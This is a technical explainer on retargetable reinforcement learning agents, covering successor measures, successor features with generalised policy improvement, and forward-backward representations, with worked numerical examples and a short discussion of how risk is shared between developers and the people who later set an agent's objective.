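# Retargetable pretrained agents: how one policy can be pointed at any objective, and what that does to risk

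## What is a retargetable agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards. Usually, a developer first writes a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent practises until its behaviour scores well. The resulting agent is specialised for one task, so to give it a different one, the developer has to change the rule and train again, usually from scratch. A retargetable agent first learns how its surroundings respond to its actions, without being given a task, and only then receives an objective as an input. The person or program that supplies the objective, called the specifier, can later replace it to change the agent's behaviour without retraining.

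*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) describes this as a move from "reward-centric" learning to "controllable" agents, which would react at once to commands like "fetch this object while avoiding that area". Its tests used simulated mazes and simple simulated walkers. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ran a single policy on a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, and prompted it with a reward, a target pose or a recorded motion. In *I-BFM* (2026), a new reward is enough to make one pretrained humanoid policy carry, push or kick.

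### States, rewards and policies

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, for which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives compact definitions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every joint in a robot. An *action* is a move the agent can make. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. They describe how the environment behaves, and they stay the same whatever anyone wants the agent to do.

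A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. A *reward function* $r$ gives each state a number. (It can also score actions, but the simpler version is enough here.) The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 counts as a half after one step and a quarter after two.

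*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) defines a task by its reward function, so a new objective is a new reward function. In Jeen's thermostat example, a controller that learned to hold a building at 22°C faces a new task if it must now hold it at 18°C. If the controller is moved from a house to an office block and must still hold 22°C, it faces new dynamics instead. Retargeting covers only the change of task, so an agent that can be given any objective in one building may still fail in another.

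The *Q-function* scores actions. It is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Writing $S_t$ and $A_t$ for the state and action at time $t$,

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(S_{t+1}) \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a, \pi \,\right].$$

An agent that has the optimal policy's Q-function can act optimally just by taking the highest-value action in each state. But the function's values combine the reward with the environment's dynamics, so they are no use once the specifier changes $r$.

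### The successor measure

The way out is to count time instead of reward. The *successor measure* of a policy is the expected discounted time the policy will spend in each state, from a given starting state and action:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \Pr\left(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a, \pi\right).$$

Since the reward depends only on where the agent is, the total reward is the time spent in each state multiplied by what that state pays, summed over states:

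$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s') \, r(s').$$

$M$ doesn't depend on the reward, and the environment's dynamics don't affect $r$. An agent can therefore learn $M$ before anyone has chosen an objective, and combine the two later by multiplying and adding. The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's 1993 work on environments with finitely many states. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) extended it to continuous spaces, where $M$ measures time spent in regions instead of single states. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier also point out that this kind of learning uses every transition the agent observes, whereas ordinary methods learn nothing until the agent receives a reward.

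An environment with three states shows the whole mechanism. From $s_0$, the actions $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ lead to $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ respectively. The states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are absorbing, so an agent that enters one never leaves. The discount factor is 0.5, and the policy takes $a_1$ whenever it is at $s_0$.

If the agent starts with $a_0$, it returns to $s_0$, which contributes 1. The policy then takes $a_1$, and the agent stays in $s_1$ from then on, which contributes $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$. The successor measure for $a_0$ is therefore $(1,1,0)$. If the agent starts with $a_1$, it spends all its time in $s_1$, for a total of $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. If it starts with $a_2$, it spends the same total in $s_2$.

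| First action at $s_0$ | Time in $(s_0, s_1, s_2)$ | Q-value for reward $(0,1,-1)$ | Q-value for reward $(0,-1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $(1,1,0)$ | 1 | −1 |
| $a_1$ | $(0,2,0)$ | **2** | −2 |
| $a_2$ | $(0,0,2)$ | −2 | **2** |

With the reward $(0,1,-1)$ the best action is $a_1$, and with the signs reversed it is $a_2$. Between the two columns, the specifier changed two numbers and the agent learned nothing new, but it now heads for the state it had been avoiding.

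Papers differ on where the count begins. The example follows Touati and colleagues and starts with the next state, while *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) starts with the present one. Starting with the present state would halve every entry in the example and then add 1 to the time in $s_0$ for all three actions, so the ranking of actions would not change.

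In one respect, the example makes the method look better than it is. All its numbers describe a policy that takes $a_1$ at $s_0$, and Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the successor measure of a single policy does not guarantee the best behaviour for a new reward, even if that policy's data cover every state. For example, with the reward $(2,-2,1)$, the Q-values of $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 0, −4 and 2, so the agent picks $a_2$ and collects 2. Staying at $s_0$ forever would have given it 2 at every step, a discounted total of 4. The Q-value of $a_0$ doesn't reflect this option because it is calculated for an agent that stays at $s_0$ for one step and then moves to $s_1$.

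The agent therefore needs successor measures for a family of policies that includes a good one for each reward it might be given. Successor features and forward-backward representations are two ways to learn such a family together. In both, a short list of numbers, the *task vector*, encodes the objective and selects the matching policy.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Researchers who build such agents call the problem *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. In Touati and colleagues' formulation, the agent first observes transitions (a state, an action, and the next state) without rewards, and condenses them into a compact representation of the environment. Later, someone specifies a reward function, and the agent must immediately produce a good policy using only elementary computation, with no further learning or planning. The standard for "good" is an ordinary reinforcement learning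 agent trained on the same data with that task's rewards added.

A user can specify the reward as an explicit rule, such as 1 at a known location and 0 elsewhere, or as a set of scored states. Touati and colleagues call only the first case "truly zero-shot" and the second few-shot, though most of their own experiments are few-shot, with 10,000 scored samples per task.

The problem would be easy if practicality did not matter, as they also observe. One could list every possible reward function up to some precision, train a policy for each, and look up the right one on request. But the list is far too long for any interesting environment, so a workable method has to exploit how the policies are related. For example, knowing how to get from A to B and from B to C helps a great deal in getting from A to C.

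Di Ventura and colleagues rule out planning and fine-tuning because both produce policies that the trained representation did not already contain. Fine-tuning gets them from extra data, and planning builds them with a separate model. How much other computation the definition allows is less settled. As the strict standard, they propose "instant extraction", which means that the computation needed to obtain a policy does not grow with the number of policies the representation encodes. A method that searches through its stored policies fails that standard but still only selects among behaviours it already has, and they treat such methods as borderline.

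The common phrase "without rewards" means without the rewards of the later tasks. Many of these methods, including forward-backward representations, practise on randomly generated objectives, a scheme Di Ventura and colleagues call "pseudo reward-free". Another common phrase, "any reward", cannot be literally true of an agent that encodes its objective as a fixed-length list of numbers. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the space of reward functions holds more information than such a list can, so the encoding is always an approximation.

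### Four kinds of agent that take orders after training

Several other systems also accept an objective after training, so they are retargetable in the broad sense. They differ in what the specifier can ask for and in what happens once the objective is given.

*Goal-reaching agents* accept a target state. They are trained on all possible targets, with a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and afterwards the specifier names one. Blier and colleagues show that the resulting values carry no information on how to optimise a mixture of goals or a dense reward, which scores many states at once. Touati and Ollivier give practical examples of such objectives, including reaching the nearer of two targets and reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places. In the three-state example, a specifier could send such an agent to $s_2$ but could not give it the reward $(2,-2,1)$.

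*Any-reward agents* accept the full set of numbers, and zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to build them. Touati and Ollivier tried the forbidden-places task in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They specified the places to avoid only after training, and the agents reached their targets while avoiding those places. The paper reports these tests as example trajectories, without success rates, so they show that agents can do this but not how reliably.

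*World models* are learned predictors of the environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term broadly, but the relevant kind predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Such a model also contains no objective. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) counts this as a strength, since the same learned dynamics can serve different reward functions. To choose actions, the agent must plan with the model. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach a given goal, carries out the first few, observes the result, and searches again. Over long sequences, prediction errors compound and the number of candidates grows very quickly. A zero-shot agent does the equivalent work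 during training instead.

That difference matters to anyone who wants to examine an agent in advance. By definition, the policies a zero-shot agent can run are fixed by the end of training, however many there are, while a planner can compose new ones on the spot. The line between planners and trained policies is not perfectly sharp. For example, the systems in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) predict future video and future actions together, but they output the actions directly, seven times a second, with no search.

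*Language models* accept instructions in words. Developers train them to predict the next token of text and then, as Zhu summarises it, apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Rewards chosen by the developer have therefore shaped the model before any user types a request. There is also no formula like $Q = Mr$ that connects the request to a reward function the model then maximises. For both reasons, evidence about language models may not apply to any-reward agents, or vice versa.

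### The safety question

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the objective and trains the agent on it, so a bad outcome can be traced to the developer whether the fault was in the reward or the training. With a retargetable agent, the reward is chosen by a specifier, who may be a customer, a stranger who downloaded the model, or another program, and who may choose it long after the developer's last test. The developer still influences how the agent behaves under that reward. Li and colleagues, for example, trained BFM-Zero with penalties for unsafe joint positions and a pull towards human-like movement, and both affect the policy whatever reward is chosen later. So even if a system has no objective of its own ("goal-agnostic", in the related usage of porby, a writer on the online forum LessWrong), the risk does not belong only to whoever gives it one. The founding papers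 offer little guidance on which risks stay with the developer and which pass to the specifier. In the checklist attached to their 2021 paper, Touati and Ollivier state that the potential impact is that of reinforcement learning in general, and do not discuss it further.

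## How do successor features let one agent serve many objectives?

The successor measure lets an agent learn about its surroundings before anyone has chosen an objective, but it requires a number for every state, and a robot has too many states to list. Successor features replace that list with a few chosen quantities. The agent predicts how much of each quantity it will collect, and whoever sets the objective does so by giving each quantity a weight.

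### From states to features

In 1993, Dayan asked how a learner should generalise what it knows about one state to others. Coordinates are a poor guide when there are walls. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) illustrates the problem with a floor plan in which state A is closer to C than to B in a straight line, but an agent at A can reach B much sooner because walls block the direct way to C. Dayan's *successor representation* describes each state by where the agent will go from it, so A is more similar to B than to C. With $N$ states, the representation is an $N \times N$ table, which is the simplest form of the successor measure.

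Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features. A feature is a number that a designer or a learning algorithm attaches to each state, and $d$ features form a list $\varphi(s)$. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, suggest thinking of features as salient events, such as picking up an object or knocking into something. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

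$$r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top w = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \varphi_i(s)\, w_i .$$

The weights $w$ specify the objective. In one of Barreto and colleagues' examples, a producer's production line is stable while the prices of its goods vary, so each new price list is a new $w$.

The *successor features* of a policy are the discounted feature totals that the agent should expect to collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy:

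$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a, \pi\right].$$

The Q-function follows in one step. Every reward along the way equals $\varphi(S_{t+1})^\top w$, and since $w$ is the same at each step, it can move outside the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}_{r}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w .$$

To value a policy under a new objective, the agent therefore needs only $d$ multiplications and a sum.

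To learn $\psi$, the agent uses the fact that its future feature total is the next state's features plus a discounted version of what it will collect from there:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(S_1) + \gamma\, \psi^{\pi}(S_1, \pi(S_1)) \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a\right].$$

This is a Bellman equation, the standard recursion of reinforcement learning, with features in place of rewards, so in principle any reinforcement learning method can learn $\psi$. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, $\psi$ is again the successor representation. Many objectives need far fewer features. If only a few states ever carry a reward, one feature for each of them is enough.

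### Choosing among stored policies

Successor features describe one policy at a time, so they have the same problem as the three-state example, where the agent overlooked the option of staying at $s_0$ because its numbers described a policy that always left. Barreto and colleagues address this by storing several policies and comparing them all. In the three-state example, adding a policy that always stays is enough. Its successor measure for $a_0$ is $(2,0,0)$, so it scores 4 under the reward $(2,-2,1)$. The best option before scored 2, so the agent now stays.

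The general rule is *generalised policy improvement* (GPI). In each state, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w .$$

Suppose the two features count red and blue balls, and the library holds three policies. From the current state, the first would collect a discounted total of 10 red balls and no blue ones, the second 8 blue ones and no red, and the third 6 of each. (These totals are for each policy's own next action. Assume that no other action scores higher.)

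| Weights (red, blue) | Policy 1: (10, 0) | Policy 2: (0, 8) | Policy 3: (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 | 8 | **12** |
| (1, −1) | **10** | −8 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −10 | **8** | 0 |

If both colours are worth 1, the agent takes the third policy's next action, even though that policy is not the best collector of either colour. It takes the first policy's action if blue balls carry a penalty, and the second policy's action if red balls do. It repeats the comparison in each new state, so it can switch between stored policies.

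Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the scores are exact, the combined policy does at least as well from every state as every policy in the library. Taking the top-scoring action once, then following the stored policy behind that score, is at least as good as following any single stored policy throughout. Choosing again in each later state can only improve on that. If no single stored policy is best in every state, the combined policy is strictly better than all of them. If the stored Q-values are estimates, each within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the agent may fall short of the best stored policy by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.9 and $200\epsilon$ for 0.99.

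*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the theorem doesn't require successor features. Successor features make the theorem practical to use, because without them the agent would have to evaluate every stored policy from scratch for each new objective.

A guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as the best policy in its library is weak if all those policies do badly on the new objective. Suppose a specifier wants the agent to touch no balls and sets the weights to (−1, −1). The three policies score −10, −8 and −12, so the agent is guaranteed only to score at least −8, although standing still would score 0.

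Borsa and colleagues give an example where GPI is suboptimal for most objectives. A traveller in a new city can go straight to the best café, which serves no food, or to the best restaurant, which serves no good coffee. Five other places serve both in different proportions, but the traveller must first explore, at a small penalty, to reach any of them. The library holds two policies, one that always picks the café and one that always picks the restaurant. For someone who wants food and coffee equally (with the weights scaled to length 1), the café and the restaurant are each worth about 0.71, while the best mixed place is worth 1 minus the penalty. GPI never reaches the mixed place because both stored policies would still go to their usual café or restaurant after exploring, so its estimate of the value of exploring includes the penalty but no benefit.

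A second theorem of Barreto and colleagues bounds how much worse the agent does than an optimal policy. Ignoring estimation error, this loss is at most $2\varphi_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the library holds an optimal policy, where $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest norm of the feature list. So an agent that has solved a similar task should do well, and one whose library covers the space of weights densely enough should do well on any task in that space.

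Their experiments fit this, with two qualifications. In a four-room environment, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones on the way to a goal, across 250 tasks that differed in the value of each kind of object. With successor features and GPI, it earned more than twice the average return of another method that also reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. But the agents kept learning during each task, so this was not a zero-shot test. In the other experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also got better at reaching the other 8. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test objectives into the features.

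### One network instead of a list

A library needs a separate set of successor features for every policy. Borsa and colleagues replaced it with a single network, $\psi(s,a,z)$, in which the input $z$ selects the policy to describe. They label each policy by an objective it is optimal for, so $\pi_z$ is an optimal policy for the weights $z$. The value of that policy under some other objective $w$ is

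$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top w .$$

These are *universal successor features*. Training the network does not use $w$ directly, and one recorded transition can improve its predictions for any number of policies, including ones the agent has never tried.

The agent can now apply GPI to any set of $z$'s. If the set contains only the new objective ($z = w$), the result depends entirely on how accurate the network is at a point it may never have trained on. If the set contains only the training objectives, this is the same as using a stored library, which works only if one of those objectives is close enough to the new one. In the café example, Borsa and colleagues trained a network on the same two objectives but also had it learn about policies for randomly drawn $z$'s, and it quickly came close to optimal.

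They also tested the method in a simulated 3D room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons. The agent trained on four objectives, each rewarding one type of object. It then did well on new combinations without further learning, including some with negative rewards, which had never occurred in training. Choosing among the four training policies worked better than setting $z = w$, and adding $z = w$ to those four sometimes made the results worse, especially with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think the likely cause is error in the network's predictions. GPI picks the action with the highest predicted value, so a single overestimate can lead it to pick the wrong action. When they trained on a wider spread of $z$'s, setting $z = w$ worked almost as well as choosing among the training policies.

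Later zero-shot agents take the $z = w$ route. Touati and colleagues define the policies by

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,z)^\top z$$

and draw random $z$'s during training. Here $z$ is the task vector, and the agent runs the matching policy without comparing it with any others. If $\psi$ is exact, the policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The proof is short. For the reward $\varphi^\top z$, the quantity $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$ is the Q-function of $\pi_z$, and $\pi_z$ always takes the action that maximises it. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own Q-function is optimal.

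Specifiers will rarely think in feature weights, but linear regression can turn a rule or a set of scored states into a task vector. It finds the weights whose predicted rewards come closest to the specifier's, in average squared error over the training data:

$$z_r = \arg\min_z \mathbb{E}\left[(r(s) - \varphi(s)^\top z)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\varphi^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\, r\right].$$

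### The features decide what a specifier can ask for

Regression returns a weight vector $z$ even when the features cannot express the reward. Take three equally common states with features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If a specifier scores them 2, −1 and 1, regression finds $z = (2,-1)$, which fits exactly. If the specifier then raises the third score to 5, because the two features are worth more together than apart, the best fit becomes $z = (\tfrac{10}{3}, \tfrac13)$. The positive weight on the second feature makes the agent treat the second state as mildly good, although the specifier still scores it at −1.

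In *Task Relabelling for Multi-task Transfer using Successor Features*, Balla and Perez-Liebana (2022) ran into the same problem with a small crafting game. The agent earns a point for reaching a crafting table only if it already carries the right materials. Collecting the materials earns nothing by itself, so regression can't reveal that they matter, and no single task vector expresses the task. For one item, they wrote a substitute vector by hand, with weights of 0.5 for wood, 1 for reaching the table and −1 for stepping into water. These weights still give the agent 1 for reaching the table without any wood. A feature for "at the table with wood" would solve this, but someone would have to add it before training.

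A designer can make any reward fit the weighted-sum assumption by including it as a feature, as Barreto and colleagues point out, but this requires knowing the reward in advance, which a retargetable agent is supposed to make unnecessary. Some guarantees still hold for rewards that no weighted sum of the features can express, according to *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018). The practical question is where the features should come from, which *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) calls fundamental.

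Good features can be surprisingly few. Touati and colleagues consider a ring of $n$ states on which the agent can move left or right. The obvious way to let it reach any state is to have one feature per state, but two are enough:

$$\varphi(s) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi s}{n}\right).$$

Suppose the ring is a clock face and the specifier gives a reward of 1 at three o'clock and 0 elsewhere. If all hours are equally common in the data, regression returns a $z$ that points towards three o'clock, and the predicted reward is proportional to the cosine of the angle from that hour. Scaled to 1 at three o'clock, it is 0.87 at two and four, 0.5 at one and five, and −1 at nine. The agent can follow this slope to the target from anywhere by the shorter route. In a $d$-dimensional grid, a sine and a cosine for each dimension are enough, so an agent with four features can reach any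 of the 10,000 cells of a 100 × 100 grid.

The same two features fail on other requests. If the specifier rewards both twelve and six o'clock, the two contributions cancel, regression returns $z = (0,0)$, and every action has the same value to the agent. If the specifier only penalises three o'clock, the agent goes to nine, although any hour except three would satisfy the request. Touati and colleagues' result is about reaching single states, and these two cases follow from the same formula.

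Raw coordinates do worse, even though they describe the agent's position in a maze perfectly. Any weighted sum $ax + by$ keeps growing in one direction, so a specifier can ask the agent to go as far north-east as possible but cannot ask it to stop at a point in the middle. On the ring, every state lies on a circle, so it is the furthest point in some direction. Touati and colleagues found that successor features built on $(x,y)$ could not solve their maze tasks, and they suspect that several automatic methods of learning features failed there for the same reason.

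### When several agents recombine their policies

The GPI guarantee assumes a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed dynamics. A team breaks both assumptions, because each agent is part of the others' environment. Teams commonly let every agent apply GPI to its own library, but Zhao and Li (2026) proved in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* that this can leave the team worse off than if it had kept to a policy it already had.

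In their counterexample, two agents act twice, and what they can earn in the second round depends on whether they chose the same action in the first. The better of two stored joint policies has them choose differently and earns 287. When each agent applies GPI alone, agent 1 picks action 0, which would earn it 134 if agent 2 kept to its stored action, 1. But agent 2 has also switched to 0, so agent 1 earns 93 and the team earns 268. A central controller that applied GPI to both agents' actions together would earn 321.

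Zhao and Li claim more than they prove when they describe the outcome as worse than every policy in the library. The outcome, 268, is worse than the best stored policy but better than the other, which earns only 213. Their claim does hold if the weaker policy is removed from the library, because removing it doesn't change either agent's choices.

They also ran two agents on a 5 × 5 grid where both were drawn to the same area. They compared independent recombination with a *synchronised* rule, under which the whole team switches to one stored joint policy. When the agents could not collide, the independent rule earned 38.77 and the synchronised rule earned 31.52. When every conflict over a cell led to a collision, the independent rule fell to 7.07, while the synchronised rule stayed at 31.24. With five agents the gap was wider, with −37.00 for the independent rule and 47.29 for the synchronised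 one. These results don't isolate the mechanism in the proof, because the collision penalty was deliberately left out of the features and no choice of weights could account for it.

That omission can make the synchronised rule fail too. Zhao and Li call the rule unconditionally safe, but their proof assumes the stored policies' scores are correct. When they added a joint policy that sends both agents to the contested spot, the synchronised team chose it and earned 7.08, although the library still contained a policy worth 31.24. The rule also cannot give different agents different goals. Their solution is a second network that learns from observed rewards which stored policy each agent should follow. With this network, the team earned 31.18 in the same setting. The network needs no retraining for a new objective, but the developer must first train it on the range of objectives expected in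 use.

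## How do forward-backward representations turn any reward into a policy?

With successor features, someone has to choose the features, and a specifier can only ask for what those features express. The *forward-backward (FB) representation*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learns the features together with the predictions. It consists of two functions, both neural networks in practice. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy for the task vector $z$. The backward function $B(s')$ summarises the ways to reach state $s'$. Each returns a list of $d$ numbers, the same length as $z$.

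### Two conditions and a theorem

An exact FB representation satisfies two conditions for every $z$:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') = \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')}.$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that falls in state $s'$ (in continuous spaces, the density of the data there). The first condition defines the policy, which always takes the action with the highest value of $F^\top z$. The second ties $F$ and $B$ to the successor measure of that policy. Their product is large for states where the policy spends a lot of time compared with how common they are in the data. (These are the versions in Touati and colleagues, where rewards depend only on the state. The 2021 paper also lets them depend on the action.)

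To encode a reward, the specifier multiplies each state's $B$ by its reward and averages over the training data:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right] = \sum_{s} \rho(s)\, r(s)\, B(s).$$

Touati and Ollivier's theorem is that if both conditions hold, $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for $r$, and this is true of every bounded reward. The proof is short. For any $z$,

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) &= \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\, r(s') \\
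&= \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s')\, r(s') \\
&= F(s,a,z)^\top z_r .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the general formula for a Q-function, the second uses the second condition, and the third moves $F$ outside the sum because it doesn't depend on $s'$. When $z = z_r$, the Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is what $\pi_{z_r}$ maximises under the first condition. So the policy always takes the best action according to its own Q-function, which makes it optimal, as with successor features.

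The proof also shows the purpose of $\rho$, which is to turn a sum over all states into an average over recorded ones. A program can estimate that average without listing the states or knowing $\rho$.

The same $z$ encodes the reward and selects the policy. If the policies had unrelated labels, Di Ventura and colleagues point out, the agent might need a lot of computation to find the right one for a new reward. The agent can also work out how well a policy meant for one objective would do on another, because the last line of the proof holds for every $z$. Touati and Ollivier suggest that when $z_r$ is unlike the task vectors in training, the agent could compare several policies with more familiar vectors and take the best action among them, much like generalised policy improvement. They did not need this method in their experiments.

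A method that handles every reward still doesn't handle every objective, because some objectives, such as spending equal time everywhere, don't add up a score for each state. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes a case where the best policy is to choose actions uniformly at random, and FB may fail to find it even if both conditions hold. The paper proposes a variant with a richer set of policies for such objectives.

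### Why F and the policy define each other

The two conditions are circular. $F$ describes the future under the policy $\pi_z$, but $\pi_z$ is the policy that maximises $F^\top z$. Training therefore has to find an $F$ and a $\pi_z$ that satisfy both conditions at once.

The three-state environment from earlier illustrates this. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses it to check whether FB training converges to the right answer. Suppose the three states are equally common in the data, and let $B$ be $(1,0,0)$ for $s_0$, $(0,1,0)$ for $s_1$ and $(0,0,1)$ for $s_2$. The task vector is then the reward divided by 3, and $F$ must be the successor measure multiplied by 3.

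For the reward $(2,-2,1)$, the best policy is to stay at $s_0$, and the task vector is $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. The next table starts from a wrong guess about the policy and shows which action $F^\top z$ favours at $s_0$ when $F$ is calculated for that guess.

| Policy at $s_0$ | $F(s_0,a_0,z)$ | Score of $a_0$ | Score of $a_1$ | Score of $a_2$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(3,3,0)$ | 0 | −4 | **2** | $a_2$ |
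| $a_2$ | $(3,0,3)$ | **3** | −4 | 2 | $a_0$ |
| $a_0$ | $(6,0,0)$ | **4** | −4 | 2 | $a_0$ |

In the first two rows, the best action differs from the one taken by the policy that $F$ describes, so the first condition fails. They agree only in the third row, where the agent stays at $s_0$ and collects 4. $B$ is the same in every row. $F$ would have different values for a different reward, which is why it needs $z$ as an input.

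If the calculations are exact and the number of states is finite, this procedure always ends at an optimal policy. But a neural network only approximates $F$, and each update changes that approximation for many task vectors at once while $B$ is also changing. Zheng and colleagues call this a "circular dependency", and because of it the standard proof of convergence does not apply.

Their alternative, one-step FB, avoids this circularity by describing only the policy that collected the data, so $F$ no longer depends on $z$. The agent takes the action that would be best if it followed the data-collecting policy afterwards, which is equivalent to stopping after the first row of the table. If that policy takes $a_1$, the agent would choose $a_2$ and collect 2 instead of 4. One-step FB still scored higher than FB on average across ten benchmark domains, so easier training can help more than the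 extra rounds of improvement.

### Training

The successor measure satisfies a Bellman equation. The time the agent will spend in $s'$ is the chance of arriving there at the next step, plus the discounted time it will spend there from then on:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \Pr(s' \mid s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[M^{\pi}(S_1,\pi(S_1),s') \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a\right].$$

To train $F$ and $B$, Touati and colleagues replace $M$ with $F^\top B\rho$ and minimise the squared difference between the two sides, each divided by $\rho$. Write $m_z(s,a,s')$ for the prediction $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$, and let $a_{t+1}$ be the action that $\pi_z$ chooses in $s_{t+1}$. After multiplying out and dropping a constant, the loss is

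$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m_z(s_t,a_t,s') - \gamma\, \bar m_z(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},s')\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[m_z(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

In the first term, $s'$ is a state sampled from the data independently of the transition. It pulls the prediction for $s'$ made at time $t$ towards $\gamma$ times the prediction made one step later. This is temporal-difference learning, in which a later prediction corrects an earlier one. The second term raises the product of $F$ and $B$ for the state that came next. Without this term, $F = B = 0$ would be a perfect solution. The bar marks a prediction from slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from shifting at every update.

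No reward appears in the loss, and neither does $\rho$, since every part of it is an average over recorded data. In Touati and colleagues' version, training takes a million steps, each of which goes as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Give each one a task vector. About half of these are random directions, and the rest are $B$ of a random recorded state, which stands for the goal of reaching that state.
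3. Use the next states of the other transitions in the batch as the independent states $s'$.
4. Adjust $F$ and $B$ to reduce the loss, with an extra term that normalises $B$.
5. Adjust the policy network to choose actions with a higher $F^\top z$.
6. Move the slow copies a little towards the current networks.

The extra term in step 4 is needed because the main loss depends only on the product of $F$ and $B$, so doubling $F$ and halving $B$ would leave the loss unchanged. The term pushes the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ towards the identity matrix, which gives all $d$ features the same average size and makes them uncorrelated.

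Step 5 applies when actions are continuous. An agent with five possible moves can calculate $F^\top z$ for each one and choose the move with the highest value, as in the 2021 experiments. A robot's joint commands can take any value in a range, so the robot cannot check them all. Touati and colleagues therefore train a third network, $\pi(s,z)$, to output an action that makes $F(s,\pi(s,z),z)^\top z$ as large as possible. This network only approximates the best action, so the robot can act badly even if $F$ and $B$ are accurate.

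The choice of task vectors in step 2 determines what the agent practises, even though nobody writes down a task. With a normalised $B$, each $z$ corresponds to the reward $r(s) = B(s)^\top z$. Touati and Ollivier note that a developer who has some idea of the later rewards could pick task vectors to match. The agent would then presumably be better at those objectives than at others, although a specifier could still ask for the others.

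### What happens to the hand-chosen features

FB agents still have features, because $B$ takes over the role of $\varphi$. To see this, multiply both sides of the second condition by $\rho(s')B(s')$ and add up over all $s'$:

$$\sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,B(s') = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[BB^\top\right] F(s,a,z).$$

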